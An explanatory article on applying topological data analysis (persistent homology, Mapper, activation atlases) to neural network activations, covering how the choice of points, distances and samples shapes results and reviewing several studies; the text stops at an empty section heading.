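# Topological data analysis of neural network activations: what the points represent

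## What is a point when topology is applied to a neural network?

Topological data analysis is a family of methods for describing the shape of a set of points, including how many separate pieces it has, whether it closes into a loop, and whether it surrounds a hollow. The methods come from algebraic topology, which studies what stays the same when a shape stretches or bends without tearing. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an essay on applying the methods to neural networks, gives the usual example of a circle and an ellipse, which count as the same shape, and the digits 0 and 8, which do not because stretching a 0 cannot give it a second loop.

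Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, survey uses of these tools on artificial neural networks. They sort the work into studies of a network's wiring, its input and output spaces, its internal activations and its training. Internal activations are the subject of the most papers.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output. It is not itself a set of points, so a question about its shape has no meaning until someone decides which things inside it count as points. Two people who decide differently can study the same layer of the same network and correctly report different shapes.

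### The activation matrix

A neural network is made of units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. When the network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation, which measures how strongly it responds. Recording the activations of one layer for many inputs gives a table called the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron.

Reading the table by rows makes each input a point. Its coordinates are the responses of all the neurons in the layer, so a layer of 512 neurons gives each input a position in a 512-dimensional space. These points form the input cloud, in which two inputs are close together when the layer responds to them in nearly the same way.

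Reading the table by columns makes each neuron a point. Its coordinates are its responses to all the inputs, together called its activation profile, and the set of these points is the neuron cloud. Two neurons are close together when they respond to the same inputs.

What one row represents depends on the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, applies the same neurons to every patch of a picture. *TopoAct* (2019), a tool for exploring the shape of activations, uses an image classifier in which a neuron in one middle layer produces 14 × 14 values per image, so each image supplies up to 196 rows and each point is the layer's response to one patch. In a language model, which processes text as a sequence of short fragments (tokens), a row usually corresponds to one token.

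The choice between rows and columns predates its use on artificial networks. *The bifiltration of a relation and extended Dowker duality* (Vaupel and Dunn, 2023) starts with this choice in neuroscience, where researchers record which neurons fire in which time slices and must then decide whether to study the neurons or the time slices. Vaupel and Dunn remark that scientists in different fields have learned from experience which option suits which question, and that the two often give complementary information.

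### Learned features as columns

Single neurons make awkward columns, because one neuron may respond in contexts that have little to do with each other. Many researchers therefore replace the neurons with learned features, the entries of a dictionary fitted to the layer's activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

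x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the number fᵢ measures how active that feature is on this input, and b is a constant offset. An encoder computes each fᵢ from x, and a decoder forms the sum. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a training loss of the form ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

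The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained such an autoencoder on a one-layer language model. The layer had 512 neurons and the dictionary had more than 4,000 features, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that published the work. The autoencoder that Li and colleagues examined most closely has about 16,000 features, of which 41 are active on average. Encoding every row therefore turns the activation matrix into a wider table of mostly zeros, with the same inputs as rows and learned features as columns.

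Li and colleagues list the assumptions behind an SAE: the network represents each feature as a single direction, it combines features by adding them, and only a few are active at once. An SAE will return a list of directions whether or not these assumptions hold, so the shape those directions form may not be the shape of anything inside the network.

The learned features, taken as points, form the feature cloud. A feature's position is commonly either its decoder direction or its activation profile, which is its column in the wide table. With decoder directions, two features are close when they point the same way in activation space. With activation profiles, they are close when they are active on the same inputs. Decoder directions are fixed once training ends, while activation profiles depend on which inputs are run.

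The two placements can differ. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that features which are often active together can have quite dissimilar decoder directions. Its graphs of features from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, also differed slightly in a later version that used decoder directions instead of correlations across a body of text.

### From points to shape

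A point cloud is a set of points together with a way of measuring the distance between any two of them, like dots on paper and a ruler. Ballester and colleagues include the distance function in their definition, and require only that it be symmetric and that no point be further from itself than from any other point.

How close two points are depends on the measure used. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. Cosine similarity compares only their directions, so a short arrow and a long arrow that point the same way have a similarity of 1, even if their tips are far apart. For activation profiles, researchers often use correlation, which ignores both the average level and the overall strength of a neuron's response.

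Separate points have no loops, so the next step is to connect them. The Vietoris–Rips construction fixes a distance r and draws an edge between every two points that are no further apart than r. Where three points have all three edges, it fills in the triangle, and where four points have all six, it fills in the solid tetrahedron. In general, as *The persistent homology of cyclic graphs* (2018) states, every finite set of points with diameter at most r becomes a filled piece. The result is a simplicial complex, an object made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

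Betti numbers count the holes in such an object, with one number for each dimension. The number b₀ counts connected pieces, b₁ counts loops, and b₂ counts hollows like the inside of a ball. A circle has b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 1. *AdaBet* (2025), which uses Betti numbers to choose which layers of a network to retrain, notes that a circle's higher Betti numbers are all zero. The surface of a ball has b₀ = 1, b₁ = 0 because any rubber band on it can slip off, and b₂ = 1 because it encloses a space.

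In the formal definition, a closed path of edges is a cycle. Filled triangles matter because a cycle that is exactly the boundary of some collection of them surrounds no hole and is not counted. The first homology group consists of the cycles, with these boundaries treated as zero, and b₁ is its dimension. The same construction one dimension higher gives b₂.

All of this depends on r. When r is very small, every point is a separate piece, and when r is very large, everything merges into one solid piece, so no single value is reliable. Persistent homology avoids choosing a value by letting r grow from zero and recording when each hole appears and when it fills in. For example, points arranged in a circle first join into a ring around a hole, which fills in as r keeps growing. The resulting list of intervals is called a barcode and has one bar per hole. Wasserstein distances compare two barcodes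 by pairing up their bars as closely as possible and adding up how far the ends have to move.

Practitioners usually treat long bars as structure and short ones as noise, a convention that *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) states outright. This is a rule of thumb, since the way the points were collected can also make a bar long.

Mapper, the other main tool, starts from a different idea, the nerve of a cover. If overlapping paper discs cover a circular path, their nerve has a node for each disc, an edge where two discs overlap, and a filled triangle where three share a common spot. With enough small discs, the nerve is a ring, like the path. The nerve lemma guarantees this agreement when every disc and every non-empty overlap can shrink to a point without tearing. Without that condition, the agreement can fail. For example, two long arcs that together cover a circle overlap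 at both ends, so their overlap has two separate pieces and cannot shrink to a point. Their nerve is a single edge, which has no loop.

*Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson, 2007) introduced Mapper, a procedure for data based on the nerve. The user picks a filter, a function that assigns a number to every point, and divides the range of that number into overlapping intervals. Within each interval, an ordinary clustering program groups nearby points. Each group becomes a node, and two nodes get an edge when their groups share a point. The paper's example is a noisy ring of dots, with the distance from the leftmost dot as the filter and five intervals that overlap by 20 per cent. From left to right, Mapper finds one group, then two (the upper and lower arms of the ring), then one again, and the edges link them into a loop.

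The points can be neurons or learned features instead of inputs. One transposes the activation matrix, so that each row represents a neuron or feature, and runs Mapper in the same way.

### Three meanings of "atlas"

A Mapper graph is one kind of map of a network's activations. Others are called atlases, a term with three meanings in this field.

A point can represent a picture. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran one million images through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and kept the activations of one randomly chosen patch from each. The program UMAP then laid the points out in two dimensions, trying to keep neighbours together. The method divided this layout into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a synthetic image of what each average represented. The resulting atlas is a pictorial map of an input cloud.

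"Atlas" can also mean a catalogue of learned features grouped into regions. Bricken and colleagues published their features as a list that readers can browse. Li and colleagues sorted the features of the language model Gemma-2-2b into what they call lobes, based on which features tend to be active within the same stretch of 256 tokens. They do not use the word "atlas", but people who ask for an atlas of a model's concepts often mean a feature list divided into regions.

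In geometry, an atlas has a stricter meaning. It is a set of local coordinate systems, called charts, with rules for converting from one to the next. Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, builds an atlas for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open language model. He clusters the activations of individual tokens, gives each cluster its own axes, and estimates a transformation between the axes of neighbouring clusters. Converting a description from chart to chart around a closed loop may change it. If it does, no single set of axes can agree with all the transformations.

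### One table, two shapes

A table small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on the choice between rows and columns. The eight inputs are equally spaced around a circle, for example eight photographs of an object that is turned 45° between shots. In a layer of two neurons, neuron A responds with cos θ and neuron B with sin θ, where θ is the angle of the object. The last four columns of the table hold learned features, which are discussed below.

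| Angle θ | Neuron A | Neuron B | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 225° | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 315° | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

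The rows of the two neuron columns are eight points on a circle of radius 1. The distance between two points is 0.765 for neighbours, 1.414 for points two steps apart, 1.848 for points three steps apart and 2 for opposite points. Below r = 0.765 the Vietoris–Rips construction has eight separate pieces. At 0.765 the neighbours join into one ring, so b₀ drops to 1 and b₁ rises to 1. At 1.414 eight triangles fill in, one for each run of three consecutive points, but they form a closed band with an open middle, so the loop remains. At 1.848 triangles appear that reach across the centre (the inputs at 0°, 135° and 270° make one), and the loop disappears. Persistent homology therefore gives a single loop with a bar from 0.765 to 1.848.

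Between 1.848 and 2, every pair of points has an edge except the four opposite pairs. The complex is then a higher-dimensional version of the hollow octahedron and encloses a three-dimensional hole, which the circle does not have. This spurious hole lasts only 0.15, against 1.08 for the loop, and a computation that stops at loops does not detect it. *The Vietoris–Rips complexes of a circle* (2015) works out which shapes the construction can produce from points on a circle.

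Mapper also finds the ring if its settings are right. For example, the filter can be neuron A's response, with intervals from −1 to −0.5, from −0.8 to 0.8 and from 0.5 to 1, and clustering that joins points less than 1 apart. The outer intervals then give one group each, the middle one gives two (an upper arm and a lower arm), and shared points link the four groups into a square. If the clustering instead joins points up to 1.5 apart, the two arms merge and the same data produce a line of three nodes with no loop.

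If each column is treated as a point, the two neurons give two points, each with eight coordinates. The entries of each column sum to zero, as do the products of their corresponding entries, so the two neurons are uncorrelated. The Euclidean distance between them is √8, or about 2.83. Two points can form one or two pieces, but they cannot form a loop under any distance, because the Vietoris–Rips construction needs at least four points to make one.

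Both answers are correct. The ring among the rows shows that the layer keeps the eight views apart and in order. This ring depends on the network as well as on the photographs. If both neurons responded with cos θ, the eight rows would fall on a straight line segment and form no loop, even though the object still turned full circle. The lack of a loop among the columns means only that the layer has two neurons with unrelated responses. A theorem called Dowker duality guarantees that rows and columns have the same holes, but only for tables of zeros and ones and a particular way of building the two complexes.

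The last four columns use an ideal autoencoder, written by hand rather than trained, with the four decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The activation of the feature East is proportional to cos θ where cos θ is positive and zero elsewhere, and the other three features behave the same way on their own sides of the circle. No input activates more than two features, and the reconstruction is exact. For example, the input at 45° is 0.71 times East plus 0.71 times North.

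The decoder directions of these features are the corners of a square and form a loop that lasts from r = 1.414 to r = 2. Their activation profiles also form a loop, which lasts from r = 1.732 to r = 2. The network has not changed, but the columns now form a loop, as the rows already did, because the wider dictionary provides enough points.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses the term *tiling* for an arrangement of features that are each active on one stretch of a curved surface, and whose joint activity gives the position along it. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained autoencoders produce such a tidy arrangement.

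### The decisions behind a result

Every topological result about a network depends on what a point is, how the researcher measures distance, and which sample supplies the data. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), which follows language models through training, is an unusually clear example. A point is a model's activation vector at the final token of one prompt, and the distance is Euclidean. The sample is 250 prompts per condition, at five layers. From each cloud, the study draws 64 overlapping subsets of 160 points and computes components and loops for each subset. Drawing many subsets gives some idea of how much a barcode depends on which prompts were in the set, but not of how it would change with a different kind of prompt.

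A point is usually an input, a neuron or a learned feature, but there are rarer choices. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a study of the image classifier VGG16 in which the points are the weight vectors of neurons. *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022) uses graphs built from attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates tokens to one another, and *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* uses whole attention heads. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses vectors that stand for human-chosen concepts, and *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) uses steps of written reasoning. A point can even be a whole layer.

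Rescaling one neuron can remove a loop under Euclidean distance without changing the network's behaviour. If neuron B's responses shrink to a tenth of their size, which a later layer could reverse by multiplying by ten, the circle of inputs becomes a flat ellipse. Under Euclidean distance, two short bars, each only 0.02 long, replace the circle's one long bar. The correlation between the two columns would stay the same, since it ignores overall strength.

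The sample matters just as much. With only the five photographs from 0° to 180°, the rows form an arc and there is no loop at any r. With seven of the eight photographs, the loop forms only when r reaches 1.414, where an edge crosses the gap. It lasts until 1.848, less than half as long as before. A real data set can have a gap like this for reasons unrelated to the network. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges the same limit for its million images, since an atlas shows only activations that the sampled data produce.

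Some changes to the sample have little effect on the graph. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022) drew Mapper graphs from ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. It compared graphs of 50,000 randomly selected patch activations with graphs of the full set. Both branched in similar ways, and at layer 16 both clearly separated the image classes. This is evidence that researchers can use a random subset of the patches, but since all the patches came from the same photographs, it doesn't show how a different collection of images would affect the graph.

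## What does persistent homology show when each point is an input?

Persistent homology of an input cloud describes which inputs a layer groups together, which it separates, and whether any of them surround an empty region. A researcher runs a set of inputs through the trained network and stores one vector per input at every layer. Each layer's vectors are the rows of its activation matrix, and together they form a point cloud. The researcher computes a barcode for each cloud and compares the barcodes between layers or between stages of training.

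The inputs are the same at every layer, so the clouds all have the same number of points. Any change in shape comes from how the network changes the distances between those points. With a classifier, researchers often also split the rows by label, so that each class (such as all the zeros in a set of handwritten digits) has its own barcode.

### Betti numbers that fall with depth

In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) trained networks to sort points into two classes and tracked the shape of each class through the layers. They built three data sets whose Betti numbers were known from the start. Later researchers studying input clouds have both built on this study and disputed it.

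| Data set | Class a | Class b |
|---|---|---|
| Discs | Nine discs (9 pieces) | A larger disc with nine holes, where the discs of class a sit (1 piece, 9 loops) |
| Linked rings | Nine solid rings (9 pieces, 9 loops) | Nine solid rings, each linked with a ring of class a (9 pieces, 9 loops) |
| Nested shells | Nine hollow shells (9 pieces, 9 hollows) | A larger shell around each shell of class a and a ball inside it (18 pieces, 9 hollows) |

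No flat boundary can separate the two classes in any of these. The networks had four to ten layers and up to 50 neurons per layer. Training starts from random weights, so the experimenters trained at least 30 networks of each design. They kept only those that classified every training point correctly and misclassified about 0.01 per cent of new points. They computed homology more than 10,000 times on the simulated data alone.

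They joined every point to its k nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points by counting the edges on the shortest route between them, with every edge counting as 1 whatever its length. They give two reasons for not using straight-line distance. First, a trained layer stretches some regions and squeezes others, so a radius that suits one layer is wrong for the next. Second, a distance of 0.5 in a layer of 15 neurons has no clear relation to 0.5 in a layer of two, whereas a count of edges means the same thing in both.

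Naitzat and colleagues still had to choose k and the radius r. Because they had built the data, they knew its Betti numbers and could adjust both values on the original points until the computed Betti numbers matched. They settled on k = 14 for the discs and k = 35 for the other two sets, with r = 2.5 throughout, so that points up to two steps apart get an edge. Full persistent homology takes a lot of computation, but they needed it only once per data set because they kept the same k and r for every layer.

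In nearly every network, both classes ended with the lowest possible counts: one piece, no loops and no hollows. Networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reached these counts fastest. Networks with tanh, a smooth function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, were slower, and their counts sometimes rose before falling. The linked rings were the hardest to simplify, and under tanh some of their loops remained through many layers. Early layers changed the counts little. In networks with fewer layers, most of the reduction happened in the last few.

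The study then used four real data sets, including MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The MNIST networks had ten neurons per layer and learned to tell one digit from all the others. The table gives the total b₀ + b₁ + b₂ for the images of zeros at r = 1.5. The lowest possible total is 1.

| Activation function | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
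| tanh | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total Betti number falls steeply, but the fall depends on the scale r. At r = 2.5, the tanh network's total starts at 6, drops to 1 by layer 3, rises to 14 at layer 5 and ends at 4. At r = 3.5, the total is already 1 at the input, so there is nothing left to simplify. Nobody knows the true Betti numbers of real data, so there is no basis for choosing one of these scales as the correct one.

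Naitzat and colleagues explain the contrast between activation functions by noting that a continuous map with a continuous inverse cannot change Betti numbers. Tanh is such a map, while ReLU can map a whole region to a single point. They attribute the drop in Betti numbers under tanh to rounding, because a computer stores the tanh of a large number as exactly 1 and so merges points that should stay distinct.

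This explanation does not easily account for the middle row of the table. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of erasing them, so it too is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, and it lacks the flat ends that make tanh prone to rounding. Layers 1 to 9 each have ten neurons, so the linear map from one to the next merges points only if its weight matrix is singular. Yet the total fell from 340 at layer 1 to 1 at layer 8.

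The more likely cause is the spacing of the sampled points. A layer can pull two parts of a class so close together that nearest-neighbour edges cross the gap between them, even though the gap remains. If so, the falling counts show that a classifier pulls the parts of each class close together relative to the spacing of the sample. This is informative about the network, but it is a weaker claim than saying the network changes the topology of the underlying shape.

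### Complexity that does not fall

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) repeated the disc experiment in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*. They sampled 14,235 points, trained 100 ReLU networks of nearly the same design on 90 per cent of the points, and saved each network at several levels of accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. Topological complexity did not fall steadily with depth, which they present as a contradiction of the earlier study. It also tended to rise during training.

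Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "complexity". Wheeler and colleagues rescaled each layer's cloud so that its largest straight-line distance was 1, and they used the whole barcode instead of counting holes at one radius. They turned each bar into a tent-shaped function of the radius r that rises from zero where the bar begins, peaks halfway along and returns to zero where the bar ends. Sorting the tents by height at each r gives a sequence of functions called a persistence landscape. They defined a layer's complexity as the norm of its landscape, the square root of the total area under the squared functions.

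Sorting does not alter the sum of the squares, and the squared tent over a bar of length ℓ has area ℓ³/12. The measure therefore reduces to

complexity = √((ℓ₁³ + ℓ₂³ + … + ℓₙ³) / 12)

Cubing the bar lengths gives long bars far more weight than short ones. If a layer turns nine loops with bars of length 0.1 into one loop with a bar of length 0.3, the Betti number falls from 9 to 1, but the complexity rises by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. A network can thus reduce the number of holes while the remaining holes grow larger relative to the cloud, and both studies would be correct about the trends they report.

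The studies also differ in other ways. Wheeler and colleagues measured loops in the class with nine holes, whereas the published curves for the original disc experiment show the number of pieces in the other class. Naitzat and colleagues examined only fully trained networks, so their results can't confirm or rule out a rise during training. Because several choices changed at once, the second experiment can't show how much each one matters.

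Wheeler and colleagues applied a variant called local homology to samples of 2,000 MNIST images, with all ten digits in one cloud. Local homology describes the structure around the centre of the cloud and treats everything beyond a certain distance as a single point. In the trained networks, the images of each digit appeared to line up along a ray from the centre. Ten rays that share a starting point, and whose far ends count as one point, form nine independent loops. The loops in the late layers are therefore a sign that the network has separated the digits. In the disc experiment, a loop was part of a tangle that the network had to undo, so the same Betti number can mean opposite things in the two experiments.

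### What counts as one input

In the experiments above, an input was a whole item, such as a point on a plane or an image. Inside a convolutional network, one image gives a vector for every patch, and the researcher must choose which vectors to keep. One option is to join all the patch vectors into one long vector, which preserves position, so a dog on the left of a photograph and the same dog on the right can be far apart. Another is to treat each patch as a separate point, which ignores position.

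*Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* tried several ways of choosing patches from each image: one at random, all of them, the one with the strongest response, or those that cover mostly foreground or mostly background. For persistent homology, it used the patch with the strongest response from each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It computed a barcode for each convolutional layer of ResNet-18, then compared the barcodes of every pair of layers using a form of Wasserstein distance.

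The pattern of distances was highly repeatable. Across 100 networks trained from different random starting weights, the distances within one network and those between that network and the others had an average correlation of about 0.91. So the barcodes reflect something that training reliably produces. The method did less well on a sensitivity test, in which the experimenters deleted the main directions of variation from a layer's point cloud one by one. The amount they had to delete before the distance exceeded the usual difference between two networks varied greatly with the layer's depth. A small distance between two barcodes is therefore weak evidence that two layers do the same thing.

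The strongest patch can also come from a different part of the image at each layer, so a change in the barcode between layers may partly reflect a change in the patch's location.

The study used Mapper graphs to compare the ways of choosing patches. With foreground patches, the image classes already formed separate branches at layer 15. This separation was less clear with random patches or the full set. Background patches also separated the classes at layers 15 and 16, which suggests that the network uses an object's surroundings to recognise it. However, a numerical score of class separation in the graphs varied little with the choice of patch, so the differences are mostly visual.

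The same problem arises with tokens in language models. *TIPS* (2026), a method for probing and steering language models, builds a separate cloud for each question, in which each point is one token of the prompt at a fixed layer. A loop is then a circular arrangement of the tokens in one question. Other studies take only the last token of each prompt and put many prompts in one cloud, so a loop is a circular arrangement of prompts. The results of the two approaches are not comparable, even though both could reasonably be described as the topology of a model's response to its input.

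*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for using the last token's vector to represent a prompt. In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can carry information about the entire prompt. The model also uses that vector to predict the next token.

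The result can depend on which tokens are used. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* found differences between models fine-tuned for different purposes when each point represented a prompt's final token. The differences were much weaker when the researchers pooled the last 16 tokens of each prompt.

### Components and loops

Connected components may be enough to show how well a network separates its classes. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, a tool for visualising the layers of a classifier, argue for ignoring loops altogether. They say separation depends on how clusters form and merge as r grows, which connected components record. A loop describes the shape of a single class, such as whether its points lie on a ring, and does not show whether that class is separate from the others.

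Their main example is ViT-B/16, an image classifier built on the transformer design that language models use, with 96.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The cloud has 200 test images, 20 from each of ten classes, and the distance is cosine distance. At a given r, Athreya and Rosen score the components in two ways:

- Purity is the share of images that sit in a component where their own class is the most common.
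- Homogeneity measures how far each class stays in one piece. For each class, one finds the component that holds the most of its images, adds up these largest groups and divides by the total number of images.

When every image is its own component, purity is a perfect 1 and homogeneity is 10/200, or 0.05, so high purity alone doesn't show that a layer has clusters. In the ViT, purity stayed above 0.95 at every layer. Homogeneity was close to 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then jumped to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11, while the number of components fell from about 199 to 33. The clustering by class therefore happens almost entirely in the last few layers.

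Homogeneity also revealed damage to the network that was barely visible in its accuracy. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory, lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, but homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 at layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 at layer 11. Athreya and Rosen also applied the tool to a version of the language model BERT that labels words as people, places, organisations and so on. Each point there was a token, and at the final layer the tokens formed compact clusters by type.

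Two things limit what the topology adds here. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that tracking components this way is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The tool also sets r to the value at which the components best match the known labels, so it needs another rule when there are no labels.

Their argument against loops holds for clusters, but separate clusters aren't always enough for a classifier. Its final step usually draws a flat boundary, and two classes can be separate components without any flat boundary between them. Naitzat and colleagues give the example of two concentric circles. The circles are separate components, but no straight line can divide them because the outer circle is a loop around the inner one. A loop can also pass through several classes. If a network had to name the eight camera angles in the rotating-object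 example, each angle would be a class and the ring would show their order. Components are a sensible first measurement of class separation, but they can't replace loops where one class surrounds another or where the classes have a circular order.

### Following a hole through the layers

If layers 5 and 6 each have a loop of similar length, comparing their barcodes can't show whether the same inputs form both loops. The activation matrices do contain this information, because each row belongs to the same input at every layer.

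Gardinazzi and colleagues use a form of persistent homology called zigzag persistence. At each layer, they build a complex by joining every prompt to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and filling in the triangles and higher-dimensional pieces. Between consecutive layers, they insert the part that both complexes share. A hole continues from one layer to the next if it can be traced through this shared part. Each bar in the resulting barcode covers a range of layers instead of a range of distances, so a long bar means that a group of prompts keeps its arrangement as the model processes them.

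They applied the method to last-token clouds from four language models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia 6.9B. They describe four phases. The early layers rearrange the prompts rapidly, the middle layers keep long-lived relations between them, a transition phase refines those relations, and the final layers rearrange the prompts again before output. The numbers differed between models and data sets, but the overall pattern was similar. They also used the same measurements to decide which layers to remove from a model, and the results were comparable to those of leading methods. This is some evidence that the stable middle phase relates to the model's performance, although criteria based on simple similarity between layers did about as well.

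*Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) connects the layers of simpler networks in a different way. The method covers each layer's cloud with overlapping groups, takes the nerve of the cover, and uses the network's computation to map each layer's nerve to the next. This produces two kinds of barcode, one across scales within a layer and one across layers at a fixed scale. Paluzo-Hidalgo presents the method as a way to track whether individual holes persist, merge or disappear, which a list of Betti numbers can't show.

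### Language models during fine-tuning

Researchers can also compare barcodes over the course of training. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* followed four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters: TinyLlama, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The researchers fine-tuned each on conversations chosen to make it more helpful, more harmless, or both, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. At regular checkpoints, they recomputed the barcodes for the same 250 prompts and measured the Wasserstein distance between the loops at consecutive checkpoints.

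Most of the movement came early. For Gemma, it peaked near step 20 of a 300-step run. To check whether a few large jumps had simply come first by chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recalculated. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, the share of movement in the first third of training was significantly larger than in the shuffled versions. Repeating the early part of training with different random seeds gave nearly the same curves for the three models they tested.

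The evidence that different goals produce different shapes is weaker. With three seeds per goal, the three goals were statistically indistinguishable during the early burst (p ≥ 0.92). The researchers report that the goals separate by the end of training, but this rests on one run per goal, for which their significance test is undefined. The difference could therefore come from the random seed rather than the goal.

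Simpler measurements also showed the early burst. The cloud's average position, variance and mean distance between points all changed sharply at the start and then settled, while the loops kept changing for longer. The study takes this as a sign that persistent homology detects something the simpler measurements miss. It may, but many of the loops are probably noise. A random cloud with the same number of points and dimensions produced about 238 loops, and noisy loops would also keep changing between checkpoints.

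Changes in the loops were only loosely linked to changes in behaviour. In the three models with no earlier instruction training, the loops changed while the rate of refusing harmful requests stayed at about 2 to 3 per cent. Only Phi-3-mini, which had already learned to follow instructions, visibly changed its behaviour, with refusal rates of 8 to 40 per cent. A finer measure, the change in next-token probabilities, showed a shift in the base models that the study checked, and it peaked at the same time as the loops or up to five steps later. A change in the barcode therefore indicates that fine-tuning has altered the model, but not how its behaviour will differ.

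### What the barcode leaves out

A barcode of an input cloud can't identify which neurons produce a shape. It depends only on distances between rows, and rotating the whole cloud preserves those distances while changing how each neuron responds. In the rotating-object example, neuron A responded with cos θ and neuron B with sin θ. Rotating the axes by 45° changes these responses to cos(θ − 45°) and sin(θ − 45°). Each neuron now peaks at a different view of the object than before, but the eight points still form the same circle and give the same barcode. Rotation also preserves cosine distances and counts of nearest-neighbour steps, so barcodes built from them have the same limitation. To find out which neurons or learned features matter, a researcher has to examine the columns themselves, or remove some and check whether the shape remains.

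The barcode also describes only the inputs in the sample. Athreya and Rosen redrew their sample of 200 images ten times and found nine or ten main clusters at layer 11 each time, compared with ten true classes. This is good evidence that the result holds for CIFAR-10 test images, but not that it holds for photographs of things outside those ten classes. The fine-tuning study has the same limit, since it reports most of its results for harmful prompts.

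With simulated data, a researcher can check a sample against the shape it came from. Naitzat and colleagues could do this for their discs and rings, but they think finding the shape of the set of all cat pictures is far beyond reach for the foreseeable future.

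## What do pictorial maps and Mapper graphs of inputs show?

A barcode lists the pieces and loops in an input cloud, but not what the inputs in a piece or around a loop have in common. Two tools from 2019 turn the same kind of cloud into a map that a person can browse. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Shan Carter and four colleagues, introduced the activation atlas, which lays the points out on a plane and replaces them with generated pictures. *TopoAct*, by Archit Rathore and three colleagues, turns the points into a Mapper graph. Both teams worked mainly with InceptionV1 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

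### From a million patches to a sheet of pictures

An atlas starts from one layer's responses to a million image patches. Carter and colleagues took one patch at random from each photograph, avoiding the edges.

UMAP then places the points on a plane in two stages. It first links each point to its nearest neighbours, with a full-strength link to the closest and weaker links to those farther away. It sets how quickly the strength falls with distance separately for each point, so links in sparse regions are about as strong as links in crowded ones. In the second stage, it moves the points around the plane, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart, until strongly linked points are close together. Neighbours on the plane are therefore usually neighbours in activation space. The width of a gap or the size of a cluster means much less, because the first stage evens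 out differences in scale.

A million dots are too many to read, which is why the atlas shows one average for each grid square. Feature visualisation turns that average into a picture. Starting from random noise, an optimisation program adjusts the pixels until the layer's response resembles the average. The score it maximises is

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

where v is the average and h is the layer's response to the current picture. This is the dot product of h and v multiplied by the nth power of their cosine similarity, so the program puts extra weight on matching the direction of v. Each sampled point is the response to a single patch, but each tile in the finished atlas is a synthetic picture of the average of many responses.

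Each tile also has a label naming the class it most supports. InceptionV1 computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. The attribution of an activation vector h to class c is

h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The gradient ∇ₕ logit_c has one entry per neuron, the rate at which the logit rises with that neuron's activation. Multiplying each entry by the neuron's actual activation and summing the results estimates how much the patch contributed to the class. For example, a neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.5 adds 1 to the total. The square's label comes from the average attribution of its patches. The estimate is straightforward in the last layer before the logits, because the logits depend linearly on that layer's activations. In earlier layers it is an approximation, and Carter and colleagues describe the top classes there as fairly arbitrary.

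### What the atlas showed in InceptionV1

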